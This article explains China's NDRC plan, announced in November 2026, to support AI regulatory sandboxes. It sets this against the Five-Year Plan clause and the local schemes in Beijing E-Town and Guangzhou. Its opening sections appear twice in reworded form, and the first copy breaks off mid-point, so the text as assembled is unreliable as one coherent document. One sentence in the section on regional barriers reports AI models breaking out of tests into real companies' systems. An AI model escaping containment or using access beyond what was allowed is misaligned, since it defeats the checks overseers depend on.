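# The sector-specific AI regulatory sandboxes announced by China's NDRC in November 2026

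## What the NDRC announced, and what a regulatory sandbox is

On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, told reporters that the commission would support "regulatory sandboxes" for artificial intelligence in different fields. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under conditions agreed with a regulator, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The official mentioned the sandboxes in one sentence of a long answer about how China plans to develop AI while keeping it safe. In the same answer, the official promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law.

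### How a regulatory sandbox works

吕, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷* ("From Static to Agile"), trace regulatory sandboxes to financial technology, from which several countries have since extended them to AI. They argue that traditional regulation is poorly suited to the changes AI brings, and that a sandbox gives AI a flexible regulatory space. Much of the difficulty is that regulators facing a new kind of product have rules written for older products and too little experience to write better rules. A small trial can provide some of that experience while exposing few people to the product's faults.

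Suppose a company has built software that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and the law requires approval before any hospital uses it. The approval procedure is designed for products that don't change afterwards, but the company updates its model every month. The company applies to the health regulator for a trial, and they agree to run it in three hospitals for six months. A doctor signs every report, the hospitals count the findings that the software misses, and the trial stops if the count passes an agreed number. The regulator might relax the rules by letting the company update the model during the trial without a new application each time. Or it might relax nothing and only advise the company on how the existing rules apply to a product like this. After six months, the regulator approves the software, extends the trial, orders corrections, or ends the trial without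 approving it.

Both versions are called sandboxes, so a company can infer little from the name about which obligations it would escape. 吕 and colleagues compared how sandboxes run in nine countries and found differences in legal authorisation, scope and governance. They describe the design of AI sandboxes as still exploratory.

Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. If the company ran its X-ray software on copies of old scans, on a machine with no internet connection, it would be using a technical sandbox of this kind and would not need to tell a regulator. In a regulatory sandbox, real doctors use the software with real patients, under an agreement that sets how many hospitals take part, how long the trial lasts and whose signature is required. A regulator may demand a technical sandbox as the first stage of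 a regulatory one. The NDRC's proposal concerns the regulatory kind. The Chinese term, 监管沙盒, contains the word for supervision, and the commission spoke of firms applying to enter and later leaving.

### The press conference of 3 November

The speaker was Wang Ruomeng (王若蒙), deputy director of the NDRC's Department of Innovation and High-Tech Development. The press conference was one of a series the NDRC called on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030. According to 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?"), a report from the press conference for the newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), the series covers new sources of growth, support for development, security, living standards and the Belt and Road. This session was on new sources of growth, so the sandboxes came up at an event about industrial policy. They came up, however,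 in response to a question about safety, which asked how China would balance development and security during the plan period so that AI grows in a healthy and orderly way.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's review of the plan and of the annual session of China's legislature that produced it, describes the NDRC as China's macroeconomic planner, particularly relevant to AI because it oversees computing infrastructure and data policy. China Daily calls it the country's top economic regulator. The NDRC can shape what ministries and provinces work on, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI services. A medical or driving product would also involve other authorities.

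According to Wang, the NDRC will find new ways of supervising and will support building AI "regulatory sandboxes" for different fields. At the same time, it will put in order the mechanisms for managing application, testing, use and exit. It will also prepare plans in advance to buffer risk, and allow more room for trial and error and for mistakes. This closely paraphrases Wang's sentence on sandboxes in the Chinese text that 周 printed.

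In the X-ray example, application is the company's request, and exit is the decision at the end of the six months. Wang listed testing and use as separate steps but did not explain the distinction. It could mean that a product first passes tests and then serves real users while still inside the sandbox, which is probably how a cautious regulator would want to run things. The meaning of "risk buffer" is even less clear. In a hospital, it might be insurance, a fund to compensate patients, or a radiologist ready to take over when the software fails.

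The last phrase, 试错容错, combines trial and error (试错) with error tolerance (容错), a principle in Chinese policy that the authorities do not punish honest failures within set limits. Wang did not say whose failures he meant. A company would want assurance that it won't be fined if its product makes an error during an approved trial. The official who approved the trial has a similar worry, and if a sandbox protects only the company, few officials may be willing to approve trials.

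The sentence about sandboxes came in the second part of a four-part answer. In the first part, Wang discussed the comprehensive law, safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, and periodic reviews to change provisions that no longer fit. The second part was about adapting supervision to a technology that is new, changes quickly and spreads widely. Wang promised transition periods for new rules, clearer requirements, and guidance and certification services to lower the cost of compliance, then mentioned the sandboxes. In the third part, Wang divided responsibility among government, industry bodies, companies and the public, and asked companies to report safety incidents. The fourth part was about jobs, individual rights and mental health.

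The sandbox was one of the measures meant to make compliance easier, alongside transition periods and advice services. Wang did not present it as a way to test whether AI systems are dangerous, though a trial could serve that purpose too. Elsewhere in the session, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), he said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that no single company, industry or country could deal with the problem alone. He proposed common international safety standards and closer cooperation between countries on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

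周's text is a reporter's record of a spoken answer, so its wording may not be exact. But its passage on legislation is almost identical to the one in 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, which suggests that both reporters stayed close to what Wang said. Neither reporter treated the sandboxes as the main news of the day. 周's headline is about jobs, and Caixin's short report leads with the law and doesn't mention the sandboxes.

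### "Different fields" and "sector-specific"

The English label "sector-specific" is a little more specific than Wang's phrase, 面向不同领域 ("geared to different fields"). 领域 can mean an industry, such as health care or transport, but it can also mean a domain of technology, such as robots or AI agents, or a type of use. Chinese has a plainer word for an industry, 行业. Wang used it in the previous sentence, where he promised compliance guidance for "different industries and fields" (不同行业领域), but not when he described the sandboxes.

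The firmer wording, 分行业的监管沙盒 ("sandboxes by industry"), appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Phoenix news site article that draws on Bloomberg coverage. Other phrases in the article also seem to have been translated into English and back into Chinese. According to 凤凰网, Wang promised to support the development of data, computing power and algorithms, whereas 周 reports a promise to improve legislation that safeguards them. 周's text is the better guide to the exact wording.

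I would not make too much of one dropped word in a spoken answer, but the difference has practical consequences.

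## What the NDRC announced, and what a regulatory sandbox is

On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning ministry, told reporters that the commission would support "regulatory sandboxes" for artificial intelligence in different fields. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm tests a product for a limited time under conditions it has agreed with a regulator, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The official mentioned the sandboxes in one sentence of a long answer about how China plans to develop AI while keeping it safe, and also promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law.

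### How a regulatory sandbox works

吕, 陈 and colleagues (2026), in *静态到敏捷* ("From Static to Agile"), trace the idea to financial technology and note that several countries have since applied it to AI. They argue that traditional regulation is poorly suited to the changes AI brings, and that a sandbox gives the technology a flexible regulatory space. Much of the difficulty is that regulators facing a new kind of product have rules written for older ones and too little experience to write better ones. A small trial can provide some of that experience while limiting how many people the product's mistakes affect.

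Suppose a company has built software that reads chest X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report, and the law requires approval before any hospital uses it. The approval procedure is designed for products that stay the same afterwards, but the company updates its model every month. The company applies to the health regulator for a trial, and they agree on three hospitals and six months. A doctor signs every report, the hospitals count the findings that the software misses, and the trial stops if the count passes an agreed number. The regulator might relax a rule by letting the company update the model during the trial without a new application each time. It might also relax nothing and only advise the company on how the existing rules apply to its product. After six months, the regulator approves the software, extends the trial, orders corrections, or ends the trial without approving it.

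Both versions are called sandboxes, so a company can learn little from the name about which obligations it would escape. 吕 and colleagues compared how AI sandboxes run in nine countries and found that practice differs on legal authorisation, governance and the limits of regulation. They describe the design of these schemes as still exploratory.

Software engineers also use "sandbox" to mean an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. For example, the company could run its X-ray software on copies of old scans, using a machine with no internet connection, without telling a regulator. In a regulatory sandbox, doctors use the software with real patients, under an agreement that sets how many hospitals take part, for how long, and whose signature is required. A regulator may require a technical sandbox as the first stage of a regulatory one. The NDRC's proposal concerns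 the regulatory kind, since the Chinese term, 监管沙盒, contains the word for supervision, and firms would apply to enter and later leave.

### The press conference of 3 November

The speaker was Wang Ruomeng (王若蒙), deputy director of the NDRC's Department of Innovation and High-Tech Development. The press conference was one of an NDRC series on the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national plan for 2026 to 2030. According to 周 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* ("How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?"), a report from the press conference for 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily), the series covers new sources of growth, support for development, security, living standards and the Belt and Road. This session was on new sources of growth. Although the event was about industrial policy, Wang mentioned the sandboxes in response to a safety question about how China would balance development and security in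 the plan period so that AI grows in a healthy and orderly way.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's review of the plan, describes the NDRC as China's macroeconomic planner, which influences AI particularly through its oversight of computing infrastructure and data policy. China Daily calls it the country's top economic regulator. The NDRC can shape what ministries and provinces work on, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, algorithms and generative AI services. A medical or driving product would also involve other authorities.

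Wang said the NDRC will find new ways of supervising and will support building AI "regulatory sandboxes" for different fields. At the same time, it will put in order the mechanisms for managing application, testing, use and exit, prepare plans for buffering risk in advance, and allow more room for trial and error and for tolerating mistakes. This is a close paraphrase of Wang's sentence on sandboxes in the Chinese text that 周 printed.

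In the X-ray example, application is the company's request, and exit is the decision at the end of the six months. Wang listed testing and use as separate steps but did not explain the distinction. It could mean that a product first passes tests and then serves real users while still inside the sandbox, which is probably what a cautious regulator would want. The risk buffer is even less clear. In a hospital it might be insurance, a fund to compensate patients, or a radiologist ready to take over when the software fails.

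The last phrase, 试错容错, combines trial and error (试错) with error tolerance (容错), a Chinese policy principle that the authorities do not punish honest failures within set limits. Wang did not say whose failures he meant. A company would want to know that it won't be fined if its product makes an error during an approved trial. The official who approved the trial could also worry about being punished, and few officials may be willing to sign if a sandbox protects only the company.

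The sentence came in the second part of Wang's four-part answer. The first part covered the comprehensive law, safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of an AI system, and periodic reviews to change provisions that no longer fit. The second was about adapting supervision to a technology that is new, changes quickly and spreads widely. Wang promised transition periods before new rules take effect, clearer requirements, and guidance and certification services to lower the cost of compliance, and then mentioned the sandboxes. In the third part, Wang divided responsibility among government, industry bodies, companies and the public, and asked companies to report safety incidents. The fourth covered jobs, individual rights and mental health.

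The NDRC announced the sandbox among measures meant to make compliance easier. Wang did not present it as a way to find out whether AI systems are dangerous, though a trial could also do that. Elsewhere in the session, according to the Sina Finance (新浪财经) news flash *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026), he told reporters that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that no single company, industry or country could deal with the problem alone. He proposed that countries work together on safety standards and cooperate more closely on reporting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents.

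周's text is a reporter's record of a spoken answer, so its exact wording deserves some caution. But 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin, has the passage on legislation in almost the same words, which suggests that both reporters stayed close to what Wang said. Neither reporter treated the sandboxes as the main news. Caixin's short report leads with the law and omits the sandboxes, and 周's headline is about jobs.

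### "Different fields" and "sector-specific"

The English label "sector-specific" is slightly more specific than Wang's phrase, 面向不同领域 ("geared to different fields"). 领域 can mean an industry, such as health care or transport, but it can equally mean a domain of technology, such as robots or AI agents, or a type of use. Wang used a clearer word for industry, 行业, in the previous sentence, where he promised compliance guidance for "different industries and fields" (不同行业领域), but he did not use it when he described the sandboxes.

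The firmer version, 分行业的监管沙盒 ("sandboxes by industry"), appears in 凤凰网's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026), a Phoenix news site article that draws on Bloomberg's coverage. Other phrases in the article also seem to have been translated into English and back. In 周's text, Wang promises better legislation to safeguard data, computing power and algorithms, whereas in 凤凰网's, Wang promises to support their development. 周's text is the better guide to the exact wording.

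Wang's words allow for both readings, and one dropped word in a spoken answer is weak evidence for choosing between them, but they lead to different schemes. A sandbox for an industry has an obvious host. In health, for example, the regulator already knows the hospitals and the software makers. A sandbox for AI agents would cut across industries. An agent that books travel, moves money and reads a user's medical records falls under several authorities, and someone would have to get them to agree on a single set of trial conditions.

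### What Wang left open

Wang did not say which fields would get sandboxes. According to 第一财经's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026), a news flash from the business outlet Yicai, he said in another answer that day that the government's "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy will give priority to dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining, work at height and emergency rescue. It will also keep building application pilot bases, national facilities where an industry can test AI before full use, in manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine. The NDRC also plans guidance that sorts AI's uses into classes. The sandboxes might cover the same industries, and the classes might determine which uses qualify for one, but these are guesses, since Wang linked neither to the sandboxes in the published accounts.

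Wang gave no list of sandboxes, no number and no opening date. The only time frame is the plan period, which runs to the end of 2030. Ren Zhongbao (任中保), another deputy director of the same department, gave more detail about a related policy at the same press conference. According to 周, Ren said the NDRC and other departments had already issued a first list of 136 large application projects, in which companies can check whether a technology and its business model work.

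It is also unclear who would be in charge. The NDRC will "support the building" of sandboxes, which might mean providing money, issuing a guidance document, or approving what others do. Some Chinese cities already run AI sandboxes, so the commission could achieve a lot by endorsing and connecting those. It could also press the ministries to set up new ones. In the third part of the answer, Wang promised better coordination between departments and mutual recognition of supervisory results, meaning that one authority would accept another's findings. Mutual recognition would be very important to a company that passed its trial in one city and wanted to sell in another, but Wang stated it as an aim for AI supervision in general.

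The largest gap is that Wang did not name any requirement that a sandbox could relax. "Wider room for trial and error" could mean that regulators would suspend a registration duty for the length of a trial, reduce penalties for mistakes, or just be patient. These are very different offers to a company deciding whether to apply. If regulators would just be patient, a sandbox would add little to the compliance advice that Wang promised in the same part of the answer.

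### The clause in the Five-Year Plan

The idea of trying sandboxes goes back to the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the press conference was meant to explain. China Briefing's summary of the Communist Party's October 2025 recommendations for the plan already lists "innovative regulation" among the proposals for future industries. The legislature adopted the finished outline of the plan, the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*, on 12 March 2026. Five-Year Plans are among China's most authoritative policy documents, and according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, they shape officials' incentives, budgets and regulatory agendas for years. The outline's opening lines give its purpose as setting out the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities. Officials learn from its clauses what to work on, and they choose the method themselves.

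The sandbox clause calls for quick and convenient ways for new kinds of business to enter the market, and for exploring new forms of supervision such as "sandbox supervision" and triggered supervision. It appears in chapter 5, "Nurture of Emerging Industries and Industries of the Future", of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, as translated into English by EUCLERA, a project on Chinese legal reform. The chapter covers many fields, including biomedicine, aerospace, robots, self-driving technology, quantum technology and brain-computer interfaces, and the sentences after the clause discuss low-altitude aircraft. Chapter 14 has a separate passage on the governance of AI in general, which includes provisions on registering algorithms, assessing safety and managing risk over a system's whole life but does not mention sandboxes.

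In the plan, the sandbox is a tool for getting new industries to market, and AI is at most one of its uses. Others had connected it to AI before Wang did. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that, around the time the plan was adopted, former industry minister Miao Wei (苗圩) wrote a long People's Daily article calling for a sandbox model for AI products and an emergency system for AI security. In June, Yu Xiaohui (余晓晖), head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, applied the plan's clause to AI almost word for word. 第一财经's *中国加紧筹建世界人工智能合作组织，密集开展政策部署* (2026) summarises Yu's article, which called for the new methods to lower the cost of complying with rules, and for error tolerance for AI technologies and applications in their early and growing stages.

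Wang had set out the NDRC's thinking on the AI industry in Shanghai on 7 July, under five headings, the last of which was safety. 每日经济新闻's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业“十五五”五大工作思路* (2026) reports that he promised faster legislation, but does not mention sandboxes. Their appearance in November may reflect a decision made after July, or only that Wang gave a longer answer. The wording did become stronger between March, when the plan's aim was to "explore" sandboxes, and November, when Wang said the NDRC would support building them.

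The plan's other method is triggered supervision. Neither the plan's clause nor Yu's summarised remarks define the term, but its plain sense is that the regulator intervenes only when a set condition is met, such as a complaint or an incident. The company with the X-ray software, for example, could sell to any hospital without a trial agreement. The regulator would set the triggers beforehand, perhaps a death or a certain number of complaints in a month, and investigate once one occurred. In a sandbox, the regulator concentrates on a few users at the start. Triggered supervision lets the product spread without that early scrutiny, which suits cases where harm shows up quickly and can be put right. It suits the X-ray software badly, because a missed tumour may not come to light for a year.

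Triggered supervision also depends on the regulator learning of the trigger. Wang did not mention this method on 3 November, but he asked companies to file incident reports, which are the kind of information the regulator would need.

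## From application to exit: how Chinese cities already run AI sandboxes

Some Chinese cities were already running AI sandboxes when Wang promised the NDRC's support, and their schemes differ greatly. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial district usually known as E-Town or Yizhuang, reviews each product before an audience sees it and then monitors it by camera. Guangzhou enrolls very small companies automatically and mostly leaves them alone until somebody complains, which is closer to triggered supervision.

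Wang named four stages (application, testing, use and exit) and promised plans to buffer risk. E-Town's scheme covers each of these, at least on paper. Its first participants are entertainers.

### Getting into E-Town's sandbox

Yuri (尤栗) is a virtual idol, an AI performer with more than a million followers online. Its owner, the E-Town company Guyu Qiushi (谷雨秋实), had already worked with well-known brands, but there was no procedure for approving commercial shows by a digital performer. Robot makers had the same problem. Huang Hai (黄海), of E-Town's administrative approval bureau, told People's Daily that the existing requirements mainly concerned human performers. Companies did not know what would count as compliant, and officials had no standard for judging them.

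In June 2026, E-Town issued a general trial plan for "sandbox approval" (沙盒审批). It drew up a separate plan for commercial performances by robots and digital humans. According to Beijing News, the procedure has four steps: an application to enter, a conformity review, the trial, and exit approval.

To apply, a company must prove who it is and that it owns the performer. The large AI model behind the performer has to pass a content safety review, and the company has to show that the technology is stable and that staff can keep control of a live show. Beijing Daily adds that E-Town looks at the company's credit record, how new the project is, and the company's ability to handle risk. The general plan is open to other high-tech businesses, but only within Yizhuang New Town and only for activities that the district's administration can license.

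Officials and industry experts then carry out the conformity review and decide whether to admit the project. They check whether it complies with the rules, has controllable risks, is new, and suits the industry. A project with a safety hazard or an unresolved copyright problem should fail at this point. For digital performers, a dedicated panel checks who owns the character, what content the model might produce, and security at the venue and online.

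For robots, Huang also mentioned whether the company has long-term development plans and "expression safety", which presumably concerns what the robot says and does on stage. Development plans have little to do with protecting an audience, so E-Town seems to be choosing companies partly because it would like to see them grow.

Yuri passed, and on 11 June E-Town gave it a "sandbox access certificate" and a Digital Artist Card, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Digital Humans Now Permitted for Commercial Shows* (2026). Neither is a full performance licence. According to Beijing Youth Daily, entry to the sandbox lets a company operate for a limited time and within a limited scope, and formal approval comes later if the trial goes well.

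### Performing under supervision

After entering the sandbox, the company must write a trial plan and pass a separate review of it before performances can start. During performances, every robot or digital human must have a safety officer. Science and Technology Daily reports that this must be the officer's dedicated job, and that the company must also retain data and report to the authorities in real time. The newspaper does not say how long the company must keep the data or what it must report.

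On 20 August, E-Town admitted three companies with performing robots. One has a humanoid that dances and interacts with the audience, another has a four-robot band that plays real instruments, and the third choreographs robots that dance in formation. E-Town reports seven robots, 14 safety officers, 16 remote cameras and a monitoring system that can follow 16 performances at once. The system tracks each robot's position, streams video from the venue, reads the robot's operating data and raises an alarm if something looks abnormal, so that officials can respond. E-Town also keeps a register that matches each robot with its company and safety officers, so it knows whom to hold responsible.

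That works out at two safety officers per robot. The ratio is reassuring for a pilot, but 700 robots would need 1,400 officers, and the district would eventually have to decide how much of this supervision it needs.

Even after entering the sandbox, robot companies must notify the supervision platform of every performance, and officials review both the plan and the content, according to People's Daily. A representative of one of the companies said in E-Town's announcement that the firm did not take entry to mean lower requirements and had, if anything, taken on fuller responsibility for safety. The representative welcomed having a clear route to approval. Zhao Hanqing (赵汗青), the founder of Yuri's company, similarly told Beijing Daily that companies are less afraid of rules than of not knowing where the rules are. Their point is believable because nobody had a procedure for considering their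 applications before the sandbox, although people who have just received certificates are unlikely to complain about the process.

In E-Town, much of the testing happens before entry, through content review and stability checks, and the trial then consists of shows for real audiences. This seems reasonable for entertainment, but it would probably be too quick for the X-ray software, since a missed tumour does more harm than a robot's mistake on stage.

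### Getting out with a licence

A company can ask for an exit review once it has completed the trial and achieved the expected results without safety accidents or compliance disputes. Several departments check the outcome together and, if they are satisfied, issue the ordinary licence for commercial performances. Beijing Daily reports that officials will end a trial immediately if they find a serious hazard or if the trial cannot achieve the expected results.

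Requiring a clean record is harsh for a scheme that is supposed to tolerate mistakes. Suppose a robot falls off the stage in the second month, nobody is hurt, and the company fixes the fault within a week. The trial has been useful, because it exposed a problem while few people were at risk. On a strict reading, though, the company can no longer ask for an exit review, so it has a reason not to call the fall an accident. E-Town's cameras and data feeds make this harder, since officials don't have to rely on the company's account. Officials may also read the condition leniently. Beijing Daily does not define an accident, so it is unclear whether a harmless fall counts as one.

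Companies also entered before E-Town had finished setting its requirements. Beijing News reports that the district will use the trial to draw up standards for digital performances, including content limits, safety indicators, and emergency procedures. This is a sensible use of a sandbox, but it means that Yuri's company began its trial without knowing in full what standards might apply at the end.

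None of these reports, the latest from 4 November, mentions a performer that has passed the exit review or gives figures for rejected applications, stopped trials or accidents. E-Town has shown that it can admit and monitor companies, four so far, but no public evidence yet shows how it decides that a trial has succeeded.

### Buffering the risk

E-Town buffers risk mostly by containing it. In June, Beijing Youth Daily described sandbox approval as a trial limited in area, time and number of users, so that any harm stays inside the sandbox. The safety officer and the alarm system are meant to handle problems during a show, and officials can stop the trial if those measures are not enough.

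Chongqing's market regulator took a similar approach in its 2024 guidance on sandboxes, which covers new industries in general, not just AI. Under it, officials tolerate and correct errors inside the sandbox, within controllable limits, and prevent problems from spreading outside it. The guidance directs them to observe more and intervene less, except on the safety of food, medicines, products in general or hazardous equipment.

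A robot is easier to contain than Yuri. The robot stays in the hall and could injure only the people near it. Limiting ticket numbers would not help much with Yuri, whose followers are online. A clip of a performance that went wrong could spread across the country before the safety officer finished the report.

The reports on E-Town mention no insurance requirement or compensation fund, so a spectator injured despite containment would presumably have to bring an ordinary claim against the company, and a small company might be unable to pay. This gap may be acceptable for a handful of dancing robots, but a sandbox for cars or medical devices would need a better way to compensate people who are hurt.

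### Guangzhou's automatic entry

Yang Jinhui (杨晋辉) compared E-Town with Guangzhou and Chengdu in an August commentary for the Economic Daily, *打破AI沙盒监管的区域壁垒* (2026) ("Break Down the Regional Barriers in AI Sandbox Supervision"), available on 中金在线. In Guangzhou, one-person companies enter the sandbox without applying and generally stay for a year. During that year, officials inspect them on site only after a complaint or report, as part of a special inspection, or to check a lead, and do not punish a first violation.

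The company submits nothing and no official considers its case, so the outcome depends on whether it counts as a one-person company. *一人公司 一人主导 全国首个“人工智能OPC”团体标准落地浙江* (吕烨珏, 2026) reports on a standard from Zhejiang province that requires one person to control the company but generally allows up to ten employees. An earlier draft allowed up to 20 employees and three shareholders. The drafters wanted to end the differences between local definitions, but Guangzhou is in another province and may use a different one.

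One person with good AI tools can sell an app to a million people, so a small staff doesn't guarantee a small number of users. The terms Yang describes neither limit the number of users nor include a testing stage. The company does business for a year, and slow harm is a problem, as it is in any triggered supervision. For example, customers of an app that gives bad tax advice may not find out until the year is over. The authorities do keep one important power, since they presumably decide when to hold special inspections. If they held them often, the limit on visits would have little effect.

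It is also unclear how much the relief is worth to the companies. *从单人成军到蔚然成林，广州南沙以硬核装备助力OPC创业* (郑, 2026), an article about Guangzhou's Nansha district, says that keeping such businesses means solving their problems with computing costs, scarce specialist data and the rules on expanding abroad, but does not list inspections among those problems. Guangzhou also waives some penalties for businesses outside the sandbox. For example, a draft list from the city's market regulator waives the penalty for a company that failed to register a change in its details if it registers the change promptly once told to. The final list of reduced and waived penalties (广州市市场监督管理局, 2025) came into force last December.

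Yang describes no exit review for Guangzhou. Perhaps the ordinary rules apply again when the first year ends. If so, the company leaves with nothing to show another city, and Guangzhou has learned only what complaints and occasional inspections revealed.

### Chengdu's principle, and how the schemes compare

Chengdu's measures for promoting the AI industry took effect on 1 September. Science and Technology Daily calls them the first local government rules on AI in China. According to its summary, most of the 36 articles concern research, the use of AI in the economy, daily life and city management, and the supply of computing power, data, talent and money. The measures also call for AI to be governed through a combination of government rules, industry self-discipline, self-management by companies and public oversight. Yang credits them with establishing "inclusive and prudent" supervision,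 the official phrase for giving new products room while guarding against serious harm.

Neither account describes an application, a trial or an exit. Chengdu has adopted only a principle on which officials could build a sandbox, so Yang is generous to count it as a third model. Only E-Town and Guangzhou have terms detailed enough to compare.

| | Beijing E-Town | Guangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Application, then a decision by officials and experts | Automatic for one-person companies |
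| Duration | Limited, but press reports give no length | Generally one year |
| Inspection | Live monitoring; for robots, officials also review each show in advance | On site only after a complaint or report, in a special inspection, or to check a lead |
| Penalties | Officials stop the trial over a serious hazard; no reported relief from fines | None for a first violation |
| Exit | Joint review by several departments, then an ordinary performance licence | No reported review |

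E-Town closely supervises companies and offers them a licence at the end of the sandbox, while Guangzhou offers a year with little interference from regulators but, according to available reports, no licence. Guangzhou's terms would therefore be of little use to a robot maker that needs official permission before it can sell tickets, and a programmer whose app needs no special permit would have no reason to go through E-Town's process.

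### Passing in one city and starting again in another

Yang's main criticism is that each place runs its own sandbox (各管一盒). A model that has passed in one province may have to enter another sandbox in the next province, so the company may pay for the same compliance work twice. Some places have tried recognising results across provincial borders, but Yang considers these one-to-one agreements a poor substitute for a national system. The problem is more obvious with AI products because they can reach the whole country soon after launch.

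Yang's remedy is a set of national baseline rules for entry, operation and exit, supplemented by detailed rules for each field. A certificate from any local sandbox would then have the same effect everywhere, and a national platform would hold the information. E-Town already has a similar system on a small scale, with one general plan and separate rules planned for robots in industrial production, commercial services and public administration. The NDRC's sandboxes for "different fields" could follow the same pattern.

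Yang also asks for a national technical standard on isolating AI systems and controlling their permissions, citing recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of tests and into real companies' systems. Those failures involved technical sandboxes, which are a separate problem from regulatory ones. A stronger barrier around a model under test would not help Yuri get a booking in Shanghai.

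China already has a national sandbox in at least one other field. In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation issued a trial plan for special equipment, a category that includes boilers and lifts. The steps are much like E-Town's, with an application, a conformity review, a trial, a technical review and a licensing decision. The administration's technical committee handles both reviews, so manufacturers don't have to persuade new experts in each province. But AI products vary far more than boilers, and one committee could hardly judge them all, which is probably an argument for separate national rules in each field.

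Wang's promise of mutual recognition offers some of what Yang wants, but it is hard to tell how much. Wang also promised better coordination between departments, so may have meant, for example, that a culture bureau would accept a cybersecurity regulator's findings. That would help E-Town's applicants, who need several departments to agree, but it would not necessarily help them in another province.

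It is also unclear what the other province would be recognising. Shanghai could accept E-Town's data on Yuri but make its own decision, which would save the company some testing. Or it could accept E-Town's conclusion that Yuri is safe but still require a local licence. Yang wants the certificate itself to be valid everywhere, which is a much bigger commitment for the cities that have to honour it.

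Such a certificate would be only as reliable as the least demanding sandbox that issues it. If a year in Guangzhou without a complaint counted for as much as E-Town's exit review, companies would have a strong incentive to register in Guangzhou, and E-Town's panels and cameras would protect very few people. National recognition would therefore have to wait for baseline rules that specify what a company must demonstrate before it leaves a sandbox.

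The case for local variety is that nobody knows yet what the national rules should be. Yang accepts that local trials have been useful, and credits E-Town with filling a gap in the rules for digital performers. Writing national rules now could lock in E-Town's requirement of two safety officers per robot, or Guangzhou's three grounds for inspection, before anyone has checked whether they work. Similarly, Chengdu's officials said they chose a government rule over a local regulation because a rule is easier to amend as the industry changes, and the city can propose turning it into a regulation after two years of practice.

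*AI立法地方探路* (2026), a survey of local AI legislation in the news weekly 瞭望, gives some support to the idea that experiments can lead to common rules. Draft regulations in Nanjing and Hangzhou would both allow limited-scope trials of new technologies whose risks are uncertain, which would put local sandbox practice into law. Wen Yuheng (文禹衡), a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the magazine that similar rules in different places show a consensus that national legislators can draw on.

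For this to work, somebody has to collect and compare the results. The NDRC is in a good position to do this because its local counterparts are already involved. Guangdong's development and reform commission issued the province's plan for AI one-person companies, and an official from Hangzhou's commission explained that city's draft to 瞭望. But the cities would have to publish accidents, complaints and costs, including the embarrassing ones. The experts and local legislators whom 瞭望 interviewed support local experiments, but they still want national law to settle governance across regions.

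## Which rules a sandbox could relax, and who has the power

Whether a sandbox can relax a requirement depends on who made it. E-Town can admit a robot band to its sandbox because its administration issues the performance licence the band needs, but it could not exempt the band's owner from the Personal Information Protection Law, which only the national legislature can change. Many of the requirements that trouble AI companies are set by authorities above the city level.

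The company with the X-ray software could face requirements at several levels. The medical regulators' own rules determine which updates need a new application. A regulation of the State Council, China's cabinet, has long required companies to register such software before selling it. The Personal Information Protection Law governs patients' consent to the use of their scans. Some of the company's trouble may come from uncertainty about how officials will classify a product that changes every month, rather than from any particular rule.

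Where a rule is unclear, a regulator can issue guidance. If a company breaks a rule during the trial, officials may be able to treat it leniently. The medical regulators could waive their own rule on updates, but only the State Council or the legislature could suspend the registration duty or the consent requirement.

### Guidance and lenient enforcement

*Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes* (Nabil, 2024) lists guidance, faster registration and specific waivers as help that companies in sandboxes often receive. Only the waivers remove a duty, and an authority needs no special power to explain its own rules. Guangzhou plans to offer guidance outside any sandbox. According to 羊城晚报's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026), the August draft of the city's AI ordinance provides for a centre to help companies register their algorithms and models and have them tested.

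Officials can also be lenient with a company that has broken a rule, within the limits of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021). Under Article 33, they must not penalise a minor violation if the company corrects it promptly and it causes no harm. They may waive the penalty for a first violation with minor consequences if the company corrects it promptly. They must also not penalise a company that can prove it was not at fault, unless another law or a State Council regulation provides otherwise.

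Local regulators set the detailed rules. Under Ningxia's provisional rules on minor market violations (宁夏回族自治区市场监督管理领域轻微违法行为依法不予行政处罚暂行办法), officials deciding whether a violation is minor can consider how long it lasted, how much money it involved and whether the product met the relevant standards. The Shanghai market regulator's 2025 measures (*上海市市场监管领域不予行政处罚和减轻行政处罚实施办法*) also cover penalties below the statutory minimum. Both sets of rules guide how officials use discretion they already have under national law, so a city can announce in advance that it will be lenient but can't create new grounds for leniency.

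Article 33 has no exemption for a serious first violation, so Guangzhou's promise not to punish a one-person company's first violation presumably covers only minor ones. Officials could overlook a late filing by the X-ray company, but they could hardly call the consequences of a missed tumour minor, so the company would have no relief when it most needed it.

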